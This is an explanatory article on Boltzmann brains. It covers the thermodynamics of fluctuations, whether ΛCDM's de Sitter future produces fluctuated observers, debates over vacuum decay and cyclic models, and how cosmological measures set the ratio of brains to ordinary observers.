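# Boltzmann brains, cosmological measures and an agent's planning horizon

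## What is a Boltzmann brain?

A Boltzmann brain is an observer, with apparent memories, that forms through a random fluctuation of matter. Ordinary observers instead arise through star formation, chemistry and natural selection after a big bang with very low entropy, meaning a highly ordered one. The term is named after the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann (1844–1906), who suggested in the 1890s that the whole visible world might be a chance departure from uniform disorder. Later physicists pointed out that chance would far more often produce something much smaller, at the extreme a single brain that lasts just long enough to have a thought. The term also covers larger fluctuations, such as a person in a room.

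Although nobody expects to find a Boltzmann brain, cosmologists care about them because some theories of the universe imply that they vastly outnumber ordinary observers. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), the physicist Sean Carroll argued that the leading model of cosmology may be one of these theories. A theory has the property of domination if it implies that nearly all the observers who have your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Many physicists take domination as a reason to reject a theory, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the number of Boltzmann brains in a model is no basis for judging it.

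### Entropy and fluctuations

Take a box of gas. A complete description would give the position and momentum of every molecule, and physicists call such a description a microstate. No experimenter can observe that much. Pressure, temperature and the evenness of the gas pick out only a macrostate, the set of all microstates that look alike at that level of detail. Boltzmann's entropy S is the logarithm of the number W of microstates in the macrostate:

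S = k log W

The constant k only fixes the units, and the formulas below use k = 1. High-entropy macrostates contain vastly more microstates than low-entropy ones, so a gas moving among its microstates will almost always move toward higher entropy. This is how Boltzmann explained the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed system never decreases. A gas at maximum entropy is in thermal equilibrium, and its only large-scale changes from then on are fluctuations.

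On this account the second law is a matter of probability, and entropy can fall. The probability of a fall of size ΔS shrinks exponentially:

P(ΔS) ∝ e^(−ΔS)

A box with ten molecules shows where the formula comes from. Each molecule is as likely to be in the left half as in the right, so the chance of finding all ten on the left is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. Having all ten on the left also divides the number of microstates by 2^10, which lowers the entropy by 10 log 2. The formula then gives e^(−10 log 2), which is also 1/1,024. With a hundred molecules the chance is about 1 in 10^30. A real box of gas holds more than 10^20 molecules, which is why nobody has ever seen the air in a room collect on one side.

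### From Boltzmann's world to a lone brain

In 1890 the mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that a mechanical system with a bounded set of possible states eventually returns as close as you like to its starting state. Gas that starts in the corner of a box and spreads out will therefore, after an immense time, gather in that corner again. Ernst Zermelo objected that entropy would then have to fall eventually, which the second law, as he understood it, never allows. He concluded that the molecular explanation of the law had to be wrong.

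Boltzmann gave two incompatible replies. One was that the universe, or a very large part of it, started in an improbable state. Physicists now generally accept a version of this, called the past hypothesis, because without some special condition on the past, the statistics that lead us to expect higher entropy tomorrow also imply higher entropy yesterday. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) gives the example of a melting ice cream. By the statistics alone, it is very unlikely that the ice cream was more frozen earlier, whatever you remember, and all other memories and records would be wrong in the same way.

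The other reply was that the universe is perhaps eternal, with no beginning, and in equilibrium as a whole, and that our world is one of its rare fluctuations. Boltzmann had already published the idea in *Nature* in February 1895, crediting it to "my old assistant, Dr. Schuetz", in a passage that Carroll reproduces in *A Glimpse Into Boltzmann's Actual Brain*. Boltzmann argued that however improbable the present state of our world may be, a large enough universe is likely to contain some region in that state. Living things can exist only in such regions, so they should not be surprised to find themselves in one. Bettini, in *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, traces much the same idea to the English physicist Samuel Tolver Preston in 1879, and notes that Boltzmann dropped the credit to Schütz when he repeated the argument against Zermelo.

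The astronomer Arthur Eddington found the flaw in Boltzmann's proposal in 1931. Observers can exist without a galaxy, and smaller departures from equilibrium are exponentially more common than larger ones. A fluctuated universe that contains mathematical physicists should therefore, in Eddington's words, show the "maximum disorganization which is not inconsistent with the existence of such creatures". The entropy of the observable universe is instead much lower than our existence requires. *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025) lists this among the reasons Boltzmann's proposal is unconvincing.

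*Richard Feynman on Boltzmann Brains*, a post on the blog Preposterous Universe, quotes Feynman explaining to first-year students what we should expect to see if the world's order arose by chance. If you look at one small part of a box of thoroughly mixed black and white molecules, you might happen to find the colors separate. If that order came about by accident, you should expect the rest of the box to be mixed, because an accident that sorted the whole box would be far rarer than one that sorted only the part you saw. But astronomers keep finding order in places where they had not looked before. Feynman concluded that the world is not a fluctuation and that its order is left over from the way things started.

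In *Can the universe afford inflation?* (2004), Albrecht and Sorbo followed Eddington's reasoning to a conclusion they called "utterly solipsistic". They wrote that the most likely fluctuation consistent with everything you know is your brain alone, with its "memories" of telescope images and satellite data, which appears out of chaos and immediately dissolves back into it. They referred to an earlier discussion by John Barrow and Frank Tipler.

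### Why the smallest fluctuation is the commonest

Albrecht (2014), in *Tuning, Ergodicity, Equilibrium and Cosmology*, later reduced the problem to the observation that equilibrium strongly favors small fluctuations over large ones. If two fluctuations both fit some description, and the smaller lowers the entropy by ΔS₁ and the larger by ΔS₂, then the smaller is more frequent by a factor of e^(ΔS₂ − ΔS₁). Albrecht and Sorbo calculated this factor for two fluctuations in a box of radiation at room temperature. In one, the radiation in a cubic centimeter squeezes into a cubic millimeter. In the other, the radiation in two cubic centimeters squeezes into the same space. The first is more probable by a factor of about e^(500,000,000) because it leaves more of the box in equilibrium.

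The description "a brain that remembers a birthday party" fits a bare brain, a person holding a photograph of the party, and a planet on which the party really took place. The planet requires a far larger drop in entropy than the bare brain, so almost every fluctuation that fits the description is a brain with nothing around it.

George Musser, commenting on the Feynman post, questioned whether a brain that perceives a whole ordered universe would be more likely to form than the universe itself, since the brain seems in a sense as complex as what it perceives. Carroll answered that the probability depends on the change in entropy, not on complexity, and that arranging a brain so that it contains an image of the universe takes a far smaller change in entropy than arranging the matter of a universe. A brain can remember a star if some of its cells are in a particular pattern, while an actual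 star needs something like 10^57 particles in one place.

The same reasoning explains why the brain's memories don't match real events. In the ordinary world, a photograph of a party is good evidence of a party because light from the guests reached the camera, and the world was orderly enough for this to happen. A fluctuation has no such history. Carroll points out that the known laws of physics are memoryless, meaning that a system's present state determines what it does next, however that state came about. A brain with a false memory of a party therefore behaves exactly like a brain with a true one. Putting a real party into its past would require a much larger drop in entropy and would not make the brain fit the description any better. So there is no reason for its impressions of the past or the outside world to be accurate.

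Boltzmann brains typically form gradually, rather than popping into existence as they are usually pictured. Most fluctuations look statistically the same forward and backward in time around the moment of lowest entropy. If a brain would take a long time to freeze and crumble in empty space, it would typically take just as long to assemble, through the same stages in reverse.

Brains on Earth come from natural selection, which works only in a system far from equilibrium. The Earth is such a system because it descends from a universe that began with very low entropy. In a universe at equilibrium, a fluctuation would have to produce something like the early universe, or at least a biosphere, before selection could begin. Carroll judges this enormously less likely than the direct production of a single brain. A biosphere yields many brains from one fluctuation, but even 10^100 brains would make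 up for an entropy difference of only about 230, and the differences at issue here are many orders of magnitude larger. Selection could therefore account for most brains only if some way of starting a universe required a smaller decrease in entropy than a brain does.

### De Sitter space

For most of the twentieth century, this problem applied to Boltzmann's eternal universe but not to the expanding one astronomers had since discovered. If the expansion eventually reversed, the universe would end long before a brain could fluctuate into existence. If it went on forever, matter would thin out until there was nothing left to form a brain.

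In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists call the unknown cause dark energy. Its simplest form is a cosmological constant, written Λ, which *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) describes as a tendency of empty space itself to expand. When a region of space doubles in volume, the density of its matter halves, but the density of the cosmological constant stays the same. The cosmological constant therefore eventually dominates, and the universe approaches de Sitter space, which is empty and expands exponentially.

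De Sitter space has a horizon. Beyond a distance of roughly 10^10 light-years, space expands so fast that not even light can reach you. Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that the horizon of a black hole gives off heat, and soon afterward Gary Gibbons and Hawking showed that the de Sitter horizon does so too. In units where the speed of light, Boltzmann's constant and the reduced Planck constant all equal 1, its temperature is

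T = √(Λ / 12π²)

For the measured value of Λ, the temperature is about 10^(−33) electronvolts, close to thirty orders of magnitude below one kelvin, but it is not zero and it never falls. An eternal space at a fixed temperature is much like the box of gas that Boltzmann imagined, except that at such temperatures it contains mainly photons and gravitons (the quanta of light and gravity). Very rarely, two energetic ones collide and produce particles of matter. More rarely still, this happens often enough in one place to build something the size of a brain. In a space that lasts forever, even such a rare event would eventually happen. Physicists dispute whether de Sitter space fluctuates as a gas does, and Carroll has argued that it may not.

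This setting also offers a possible way for a small fluctuation to produce the beginning that natural selection would need. Inflation, a hypothetical burst of extremely rapid expansion in the very early universe, could start from a tiny region and leave nearly all of the surrounding de Sitter space in equilibrium. Albrecht and Sorbo calculated that such a start is exponentially more likely than a big bang without inflation. They saw this as a way out of the paradox, since one inflated region contains many brains, along with their bodies and planets. But in 2002 Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind had found that inflation is by far the rarer event, counting only the entropy inside the horizon of the inflating region. Albrecht and Sorbo left the conflict for a future theory of quantum gravity to resolve.

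### Credence, evidence and plans

If some theory does imply domination, what you should believe about yourself is a question about probability. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A prior is your credence in a hypothesis before you take your evidence into account, and the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses so that the new credences add up to 1.

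Invented numbers can illustrate Feynman's argument. Suppose you start with credence 0.9 that the world is a fluctuation and 0.1 that it had an orderly beginning, and you point a telescope at a new patch of sky. The chance of finding order there is 0.01 if the world is a fluctuation (the real figure would be far lower) and 0.9 if it had an orderly beginning. You find order. Multiplying each credence by the matching chance gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so your credence in the fluctuation drops to 0.009/0.099, or about 0.09. A second orderly patch lowers it to about 0.001.

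That refutes Boltzmann's proposal as long as you can trust that you looked. It is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis that you are a lone brain. Your present experience has a likelihood of 1 both if you are an ordinary observer who saw two orderly patches and if you are a Boltzmann brain with a false memory of seeing them, so Bayes's rule leaves your credences in the two hypotheses unchanged. Carroll (2008), in *What if Time Really Exists?*, treated the fluctuation picture as falsified by observation. His 2017 paper concedes that data cannot rule out such observers and relies instead on cognitive instability, the objection that a theory of this kind, if believed, removes the grounds for believing it.

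Choosing between those two hypotheses is a matter of self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when you are in a world rather than about what the world is like. You could know every physical fact about a universe that contains both kinds of observer and still not know which kind you are. *Realism about the external world* (2026) asks which probability, "if any", you should give to being one or the other.

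Whether you think you are a Boltzmann brain might affect what you do. An agent's planning horizon is how far in the future an outcome can be and still affect what the agent chooses. A brain that will dissolve within the second has no reason to save for a retirement decades away.

An argument from the cosmological constant to a decision about how much to save has four steps. First, the physics has to produce enough Boltzmann brains. Second, a counting rule has to turn their number into a proportion of all observers, which is difficult when the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many Boltzmann brains and ordinary observers. Third, a principle about self-locating belief has to turn that proportion into the agent's credence that it is a Boltzmann brain. Fourth, that credence, together with the agent's values and decision rule, has to change its choice.

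## Does our best cosmology predict that Boltzmann brains outnumber us?

Cosmologists call their standard model ΛCDM, after the cosmological constant (Λ) and cold dark matter, the slow-moving unseen matter that helps hold galaxies together. Taken at face value, ΛCDM predicts that Boltzmann brains outnumber us, because they keep forming in de Sitter space long after the last star has died. This holds only if empty de Sitter space fluctuates in a way that really produces brains, and lasts long enough for them to outnumber us. Physicists dispute the first condition, and nobody can yet confirm the second.

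### Two toy universes

To find out how long is long enough, Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each about the size of our observable universe, or 10^78 cubic meters. Universe A lasts 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of our universe. Universe B lasts e^(10^122) seconds, about how long a system with the entropy of our de Sitter horizon would take to return to its starting state.

Both universes have the same number of ordinary observers, because such observers live only in the aftermath of the big bang and the extra time in B adds none. If only Earth is inhabited, the total is the 10^11 or so people who have ever lived. For an upper limit, Carroll assumes 10^24 stars and allows 10^100 observers per star, in case advanced civilizations run conscious simulations. The total is therefore between 10^11 and 10^124.

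For Boltzmann brains, Carroll treats de Sitter space as a thin gas of photons and gravitons at temperature T. The entropy of such a gas is about equal to the number of particles in it, and each particle carries an energy of about T. A brain whose mass is equivalent to an energy M therefore uses up M/T particles, and the entropy falls by

ΔS ≈ M/T

Suppose that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, which together weigh about a gram. Each is equivalent to about 10^9 electronvolts, so M is about 6 × 10^32 electronvolts. Dividing by the de Sitter temperature of 10^(−33) electronvolts gives a ΔS of about 10^66. The rate at which brains form is then

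Γ ≈ e^(−ΔS) ≈ e^(−10^66)

The expected number of brains is this rate multiplied by the universe's volume and lifetime. For A, the volume times the lifetime is 10^96, or about e^221, so the expected number is e^(221 − 10^66), which is effectively zero. For B, the expected number is about e^(10^122 − 10^66). Subtracting 10^66 changes the exponent by only one part in 10^56, so the number is still about e^(10^122).

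| | Lifetime in seconds | Ordinary observers | Boltzmann brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe A | 10^18 | 10^11 to 10^124 | practically 0 |
| Universe B | e^(10^122) | 10^11 to 10^124 | about e^(10^122) |

Omitting the units from the rate above would normally be a mistake, but here they make no difference. Switching from seconds to Planck times, which are about 10^(−43) seconds long, multiplies B's lifetime by 10^43, or e^99, and so adds 99 to an exponent of 10^122. Carroll's paper gives the volume as 10^78 cubic centimeters, which is too small by a factor of a million, but this doesn't change the conclusion either.

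The definition of a brain matters almost as little. A human brain weighs about 1,400 grams, which raises ΔS to about 10^69. Carroll does not take the formula this far, but for a galaxy with 10^12 times the mass of the Sun, it gives a ΔS of about 10^111. So even if an observer could not exist without a whole galaxy, fluctuated observers would still dominate universe B. Gott (2008), in *Boltzmann Brains*, cites estimates that put the average wait for a brain at about e^(10^50). That exponent is smaller than Carroll's by a factor of 10^16, but the conclusion about each universe is the same. It depends only on whether brains form at all and whether the universe lasts longer than about e^(10^66), in any unit of time.

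### A universe with finitely many states

A ΛCDM universe never ends, so it appears to outlast even universe B. The main argument that it also fluctuates comes from *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (Dyson, Kleban and Susskind, 2002), which borrows an idea called horizon complementarity from the study of black holes. It holds that physics should describe only one side of a horizon at a time, and that this side is a complete system. On this view, everything within your horizon in de Sitter space is a sealed box, and the horizon encodes whatever you would otherwise call the rest of the universe.

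The box has a limited number of states. A de Sitter horizon has an entropy proportional to its area,

S = 3π / GΛ

where G is Newton's gravitational constant. For the measured value of Λ this is about 10^122, which Dyson and colleagues round to 10^120. If entropy is the logarithm of the number of states, there are about e^(10^122) of them. A quantum version of Poincaré's theorem then applies. Nothing can leave, so the box never settles down for good.

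Dyson and colleagues worried about whole universes rather than lone brains. They estimated the wait for a fluctuation that restarts inflation at about e^(10^120) and asked what else would appear during that time. By their count, about e^(10^100) microstates look just like our present universe, but only e^(10^10) of those could have evolved from the start of inflation. Nearly all the others came to look this way through a long run of coincidences.

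Livable universes that differ from ours would be more common still. The radiation left over from the big bang is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Dyson and colleagues imagine a universe with the same chemical elements but with radiation at 10 degrees. The extra heat should have destroyed its fragile atomic nuclei early on, so such a universe can arise only through an extremely unlikely event. But there are so many more states like this that they would vastly outnumber universes like ours. In a universe that kept recurring, a typical astronomer would find that the laws of physics could not explain their observations.

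The argument assumes that the cosmological constant is truly constant, that complementarity holds for de Sitter space, and that quantum states evolve without losing information. Dyson and colleagues concluded that the first assumption may be false. Albrecht and Sorbo connected the argument to Boltzmann brains two years later.

Soon afterwards, in *The Trouble with De Sitter Space*, Naureen Goheer, Kleban and Susskind proved that a de Sitter space with finite entropy cannot have the exact symmetry of the classical one. They argued from this that a de Sitter phase cannot last longer than its recurrence time. That limit does not stop Boltzmann brains from outnumbering ordinary observers, because the recurrence time is the lifetime of universe B, and the brains become the majority vastly sooner.

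More recently, *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026) questioned whether recurrences mean anything. It argues that no experiment could observe them even in principle, because a heavier and sturdier detector leaves fewer states of de Sitter space accessible. It also describes models that have finite entropy but no recurrences, because many of their properties keep changing at random. The models matter more here than the point about detectors, because a count of observers includes whoever exists, whether or not anyone could detect them. Carroll has made much the same point in reply to an earlier argument of this kind.

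### Can anything happen in a stationary state?

In *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014) accept that de Sitter space has a temperature but deny that this leads to Boltzmann brains. Their argument uses the many-worlds version of quantum mechanics, in which the quantum state completely describes reality. On this view, an event occurs when the state splits into branches that no longer interfere with each other, a process physicists call decoherence.

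Boddy and colleagues point out that physicists use the word "fluctuation" for three different things. A vacuum fluctuation is the spread in a quantity that has no definite value, such as the position of an electron in an atom, and it involves no change over time. A measurement-induced fluctuation is the scatter in repeated measurements of such a quantity. A Boltzmann fluctuation is a real change over time, like those in a box of gas, and is the kind that could produce a brain.

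Gas can fluctuate like this because its molecules keep moving even while its temperature and pressure hold steady. The vacuum of de Sitter space has no such hidden motion. It is a stationary state, so nothing about it changes over time. A working particle detector would register heat there, but the vacuum contains no detectors, and any detector left in it would come to equilibrium and stop changing. An outside observer who measured the vacuum would have a tiny chance of finding a brain, but there is no outside observer, so no brain ever forms.

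Our universe is not in this vacuum yet. According to the cosmic no-hair theorem, each horizon-sized region approaches the vacuum as matter and radiation drift out across the horizon and don't come back. This takes a few Hubble times (one Hubble time is roughly the present age of the universe), a tiny fraction of the wait for a brain, so only a small, finite number of brains could form before the region settled into the vacuum.

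But disturbances can leave only if there is somewhere for them to go. Boddy and colleagues note that the fluctuations left over in a system are proportional to one over the square root of the number of states in its surroundings, so they vanish completely only if that number is infinite. If Dyson and colleagues are right that the horizon seals off a finite system, each disturbance eventually returns. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2015), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum*, concede that the Boltzmann brain problem is probably real in an eternal universe of this kind.

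They think our vacuum could avoid these fluctuations even under complementarity if the laws of physics also allow a vacuum with a cosmological constant of exactly zero. String theory may well allow one. Flat empty space has infinite entropy, so the whole theory would then have infinitely many states. The dispute over fluctuations therefore depends largely on whether the number of states is finite, and we don't yet have the theory of quantum gravity needed to answer that.

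In *Decoherent histories approach to the cosmological measure problem* (2016), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd rejects the claim that nothing happens in a stationary state. He uses a method that assigns probabilities to histories, or sequences of events, without requiring a measurement. The method works as long as the alternative histories don't interfere. His simplest example is a quantum oscillator, the counterpart of a swinging pendulum, in its lowest-energy state. You can describe it by its energy, which never changes, or by its phase (how far it is through its swing), which advances step by step. Both descriptions meet the non-interference condition. You can likewise describe the de Sitter vacuum as a set of histories, and in some of them brains form.

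Boddy and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. If brains exist under one description but not another, the number of observers in the universe depends on which description a physicist chooses, and they find that unacceptable. Carroll adds that Lloyd's criterion would put Boltzmann brains in almost every cosmological model, including flat empty space at absolute zero. Both are good reasons to doubt the criterion, but the proposed replacement is still only a conjecture. It holds that there is an objective way to divide the world into large objects and their environment, and that only a branching of the large objects should count as an event.

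Carroll reports a second loophole, from Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel. A region that contains changing observers can still look stationary when described on its own, if each of the observers' states is paired with a different state of the world outside. Carroll doubts that ordinary cosmic evolution leads to this arrangement, but he thinks both loopholes deserve more work.

Lloyd thinks Boltzmann brains form but doesn't believe they dominate. He calculates that a patch big enough to restart inflation could need less energy than a brain, which would make it the more common fluctuation. A new round of inflation, with its ordinary observers, would then usually begin before a brain appeared. Albrecht and Sorbo reached the same conclusion, but it conflicts with the way Dyson and colleagues count entropy. Boddy and colleagues can't rely on it either, because their argument against brains forming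 in the vacuum also rules out inflation restarting there.

Other versions of quantum mechanics may give different answers. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, so they either form a brain or they don't. *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* (2015) presents this as an advantage over many-worlds, whose supporters disagree about whether anything happens in a stationary state. Carroll says arguments like his also apply to Bohmian mechanics.

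Gott rejects Boltzmann brains for a different reason. The photons an observer detects in de Sitter space depend on how the observer is moving, and he argues that any brains made from those photons do too. He compares this to an accelerating detector in flat empty space, which registers heat where a detector at rest finds none. He thinks the only real particles are those an actual detector extracts from the vacuum, and he concludes that an observer might see a thermal Boltzmann brain but could never be one.

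### Vacuum decay

Even if brains form, they won't dominate a universe whose de Sitter phase ends soon enough. Vacuum decay is one way it could end. If empty space has a lower-energy state available, a tiny region can jump to it by quantum tunneling and become a bubble that grows at nearly the speed of light. The new state must have zero or negative energy, since positive energy would produce another de Sitter space.

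The bubbles also have to form quickly, because the space between them is expanding exponentially. Two bubbles that start too far apart will never meet, and the gap between them keeps growing. The required rate follows from a short calculation that Carroll doesn't spell out. Let H be the expansion rate, so that 1/H is the Hubble time, and suppose that n bubbles form per unit of volume per unit of time. Without bubbles, the volume of space would grow as e^(3Ht). A bubble can reach a given point only if it starts within about 1/H of it, so the chance that the point has escaped all bubbles falls as e^(−4πnt/3H³). The volume still in the old vacuum is the product of the two:

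e^((3H − 4πn/3H³) t)

The total volume of undecayed space shrinks only if the bubble nucleation rate n is greater than 9H⁴/4π, which is about 0.7 bubbles per Hubble volume per Hubble time. Gott finds that bubbles begin to link up across space at some rate below 0.24 in the same units. At much lower rates, any particular place will almost certainly decay eventually, but the total undecayed volume grows without limit, with room for any number of Boltzmann brains.

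Don Page used this reasoning in 2006 to argue that our vacuum must decay within about 20 billion years. According to Gott, Page had in mind bubbles with nothing inside them, not even space. The decay rate can't be much higher than the minimum this reasoning requires, or the universe would probably have decayed already. Carroll calculates that even at one bubble per Hubble volume per Hubble time, the chance of one reaching Earth in a given century is about 10^(−8).

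Known physics might cause the decay. The Higgs field has a nonzero value everywhere in empty space, and its energy might be lower at some much larger value. *The Higgs Boson vs. Boltzmann Brains* (Carroll, 2013) describes a paper in which Carroll and Boddy asked whether a transition to that larger value could end the de Sitter phase in time. The answer depends mainly on the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. The decay would be fast enough if the top quark had a mass of about 178 GeV (billion electronvolts). If the top quark were much heavier, the decay should already have happened.

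The consensus measurement at the time was 173.20 ± 0.87 GeV, more than five standard errors too low. At that mass, bubbles form but are too rare to fill space, and whether brains dominate then depends on how you count observers in an infinite volume. A less precise measurement of 176.7 ± 3.6 GeV was consistent with 178, but Carroll expected the consensus figure to hold up. If it did, something beyond the known particles would have to destabilize the vacuum.

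### A universe that repeats

Dyson and colleagues also considered that the universe might avoid the problem by following a restricted path through its possible states and rarely visiting the bad ones, but they thought this very unlikely. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani, 2026) presents a model of this kind. It still assumes a finite number of states, which Boddy and colleagues needed to avoid.

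A quantum state with many possible energies behaves like a set of clock hands, each turning at a speed set by one of the energies. If the speeds have no common measure, the hands never all return to their starting positions at the same moment, and over time they come close to every possible arrangement. Most of those arrangements are near equilibrium, and small fluctuations far outnumber large ones. Now suppose that every energy, measured from the lowest, is a whole-number multiple of some tiny energy ω. All the hands then return together after a time

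T = 2π / ω

and the universe repeats exactly. (T here is a time, not a temperature.) It never visits most of the arrangements, so the usual formula for the frequency of fluctuations doesn't apply.

Carroll and colleagues simulated a small system with 111 states, divided into macrostates of 1, 10 and 100 states. They gave the states random whole-number energies between 1 and 1,000 and started the system in the smallest macrostate. Its entropy rose quickly, fluctuated near the maximum for most of the period, and then dropped back to its starting value. In a universe like this, the large drop would be a big crunch followed by a big bang. One such event per cycle could produce more observers than all the small fluctuations in between, if the cycle is short.

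The limit on its length comes from the numbers for universes A and B. With brains forming at a rate of e^(−10^66), ordinary observers stay ahead if the period is less than about e^(10^66). For the shortest plausible period, Carroll and colleagues take ω to be the energy of a single photon with a wavelength as long as the de Sitter horizon is distant, which gives about 10^10 years. The allowed range is therefore

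10^10 years ≤ T ≤ e^(10^66)

This is a very wide range, but it isn't guaranteed. If the energies were spread evenly over all e^(10^122) states, ω would be so small that the period would be about e^(10^122), and Boltzmann brains would outnumber ordinary observers. Carroll and colleagues argue that many states could share the same energy, which would allow a larger ω. They don't know why the energies should be multiples of one number, or why the universe should start with such low entropy. They also can't yet say how the model's quantum states correspond to ordinary space and time. So the model shows that a universe with a finite number of states need not be dominated by Boltzmann brains, but it gives little reason to think that ours isn't.

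### Is dark energy constant?

All of this assumes that dark energy is a cosmological constant, which Carroll and colleagues call "plausible but not certain". *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* says the evidence still seems to point to a de Sitter future, "despite some recent claims", but this is a theorist's judgment, not a new measurement.

The main alternative is that dark energy comes from quintessence, a field whose energy can change. Carroll describes this as the simplest way to avoid Boltzmann brains, but notes that it needs extremely small and finely tuned numbers. The field's energy might fall slowly to zero, ending the exponential expansion. Gott also mentions Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok's cyclic model, in which the present expansion gives way to a new big bang after perhaps a trillion years. That is much too soon for any Boltzmann brains to be likely, so such a universe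 would resemble A.

Evidence that dark energy is changing would not by itself settle whether Boltzmann brains outnumber us. Suppose Λ fell to a hundredth of its present value and then stayed there. By the formulas above, the de Sitter temperature would drop by a factor of 10, and the ΔS needed for a brain would rise from 10^66 to 10^67. Brains would form far more slowly, but with unlimited time they would still come to dominate. To prevent that, dark energy would have to keep falling toward zero quickly enough, or the de Sitter phase would have to end in some other way. Astronomers can't confirm either from dark energy's past behavior, because they can measure it over only roughly the past 10^10 years and the prediction depends on the next e^(10^66) years.

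## How does the choice of measure decide which observers dominate?

Carroll could count the observers in universes A and B because both were finite. Many cosmologists think our universe is part of something infinite, with infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, so the ratio of one to the other is undefined. A measure is a rule that assigns relative frequencies to events when each kind happens infinitely often. Physicists have proposed dozens of measures, and Boltzmann brains dominate under some but not others. Janssen still described the problem as unsolved in June 2026.

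### Why both kinds of observer are infinite in number

A vacuum here means a possible state of empty space, with its own dark energy and particle masses. Inflation can take place in a high-energy vacuum called a false vacuum. The false vacuum decays by forming bubbles of lower-energy vacuum, each of which can become a pocket universe with its own big bang. Decay is usually so slow that the space between the bubbles expands faster than they can fill it. The false vacuum therefore grows forever and keeps producing pockets, a process called eternal inflation. Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, points out that one sufficiently long-lived false vacuum is enough for eternal inflation, and that string theory seems to contain a very large number of them.

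Each pocket is also infinite on the inside, so it contains either no observers or infinitely many, as *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (Bousso, Freivogel and Yang, 2007) explains. The number of ordinary observers was fixed in universes A and B, but here it is unlimited, as is the number of brains.

To see why this matters, write O for an ordinary observer and B for a Boltzmann brain, and list them alternately:

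O B O B O B O B …

However far you read, about half the entries are brains. Now list them again, taking two ordinary observers for each brain:

O O B O O B O O B …

This time a third of the entries are brains. Both lists contain the same observers, each exactly once, because neither kind ever runs out. With only six of each, the second pattern would use up the ordinary observers after three brains, and the three remaining brains would bring the share back to half. With infinitely many of each, you can get any share by choosing a suitable order.

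Most measures use a cutoff, a boundary in spacetime, to set the order in which events are counted. You count the events of each kind before the boundary, take the ratio, and find the limit it approaches as you move the boundary later. The shape of the boundary determines which observers are counted early.

### The scale-factor cutoff

De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, worked out the ratio for a boundary based on how much space has expanded. Imagine a patch of inflating space with dust scattered evenly over it. As space expands, the grains drift apart. If the distance between neighboring grains has grown by a factor a, the scale-factor time is

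t = ln a

One unit of t is one local Hubble time, during which distances grow by a factor of e. The boundary lies where the dust has thinned to a chosen density, so a region that expands faster reaches it in less time on an ordinary clock.

The next step is to find how much of space each vacuum occupies. Let f_i be the share of the volume in vacuum i at time t, and let κ_ij be the rate at which vacuum j turns into vacuum i, per Hubble volume per Hubble time. Then

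df_i/dt = Σ_j κ_ij f_j − κ_i f_i

The sum is what vacuum i gains from the others, and the last term is what it loses, where κ_i is its total decay rate. If every inflating vacuum can eventually be reached from every other, their proportions settle to fixed values that don't depend on how the multiverse began. Their volumes all grow as e^((3−q)t), where q is a tiny number, usually about equal to the decay rate of the longest-lived vacuum.

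The last step is to count observers. Ordinary observers appear only in the aftermath of a big bang, so their number depends on how fast new pockets form. Boltzmann brains can appear at any time, so their number depends on the whole volume of the vacuum they live in. If pockets of vacuum I form inside a false vacuum F, and brains form in I at the rate κ_BB, then

brains / ordinary observers ≈ κ_BB f_I / (κ_IF f_F)

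Boltzmann-brain formation rates are so extreme that De Simone and colleagues ignore any factor between e^(−10^14) and e^(10^14). The answer would be the same even if life had only one chance in 10^1000 of evolving in a region the size of our observable universe in a Hubble time.

### A model with three vacua

Their simplest model has a false vacuum F, a vacuum I that contains all the observers, and a vacuum B that nothing leaves:

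F → I → B

If everything starts in F, the solution of the rate equation is

f_F = e^(−κ_IF t)

f_I = [κ_IF / (κ_BI − κ_IF)] × (e^(−κ_IF t) − e^(−κ_BI t))

This example uses invented rates because realistic ones are too small to write as decimals. Brains form in I at a rate of 0.001. Suppose first that F decays at a rate of 0.01 and I at 0.1. The share of I then settles at a ninth of the share of F, and the ratio of brains to ordinary observers settles at 0.001 × (1/9) / 0.01, or about 0.011. When F decays much more slowly than I, the ratio is κ_BB/κ_BI, the brain-formation rate divided by the decay rate of I.

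Swapping the two decay rates, so that F decays at 0.1 and I at 0.01, changes the ratio to 0.011 × (e^(0.09t) − 1), which grows without limit.

| Scale-factor time t | Brains per ordinary observer if F outlasts I | Brains per ordinary observer if I outlasts F |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.011 | 730,000 |

If F outlasts I, F keeps producing new pockets, so most of the volume of I at any time is young. If I outlasts F, most of the volume of I is in huge old pockets that emptied out long ago, where only Boltzmann brains form.

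The second case looks more like our world, because low-energy vacua such as ours typically decay more slowly than high-energy ones. But the model leaves out the very rare jumps of a region of I back up to F. If these happen at a rate of 10^(−10), the ratio in the second case stops growing at about nine million.

A more realistic model adds a vacuum D that lives longer than any other and contains no ordinary observers. D fills nearly all of space, and occasionally a region of it jumps up to F. Because D outlasts every other vacuum, these jumps keep replenishing F, and the ratio in I returns to κ_BB/κ_BI even though F decays faster than I. With the rates of the second case, this ratio is 0.001/0.01, or one brain for every ten ordinary observers.

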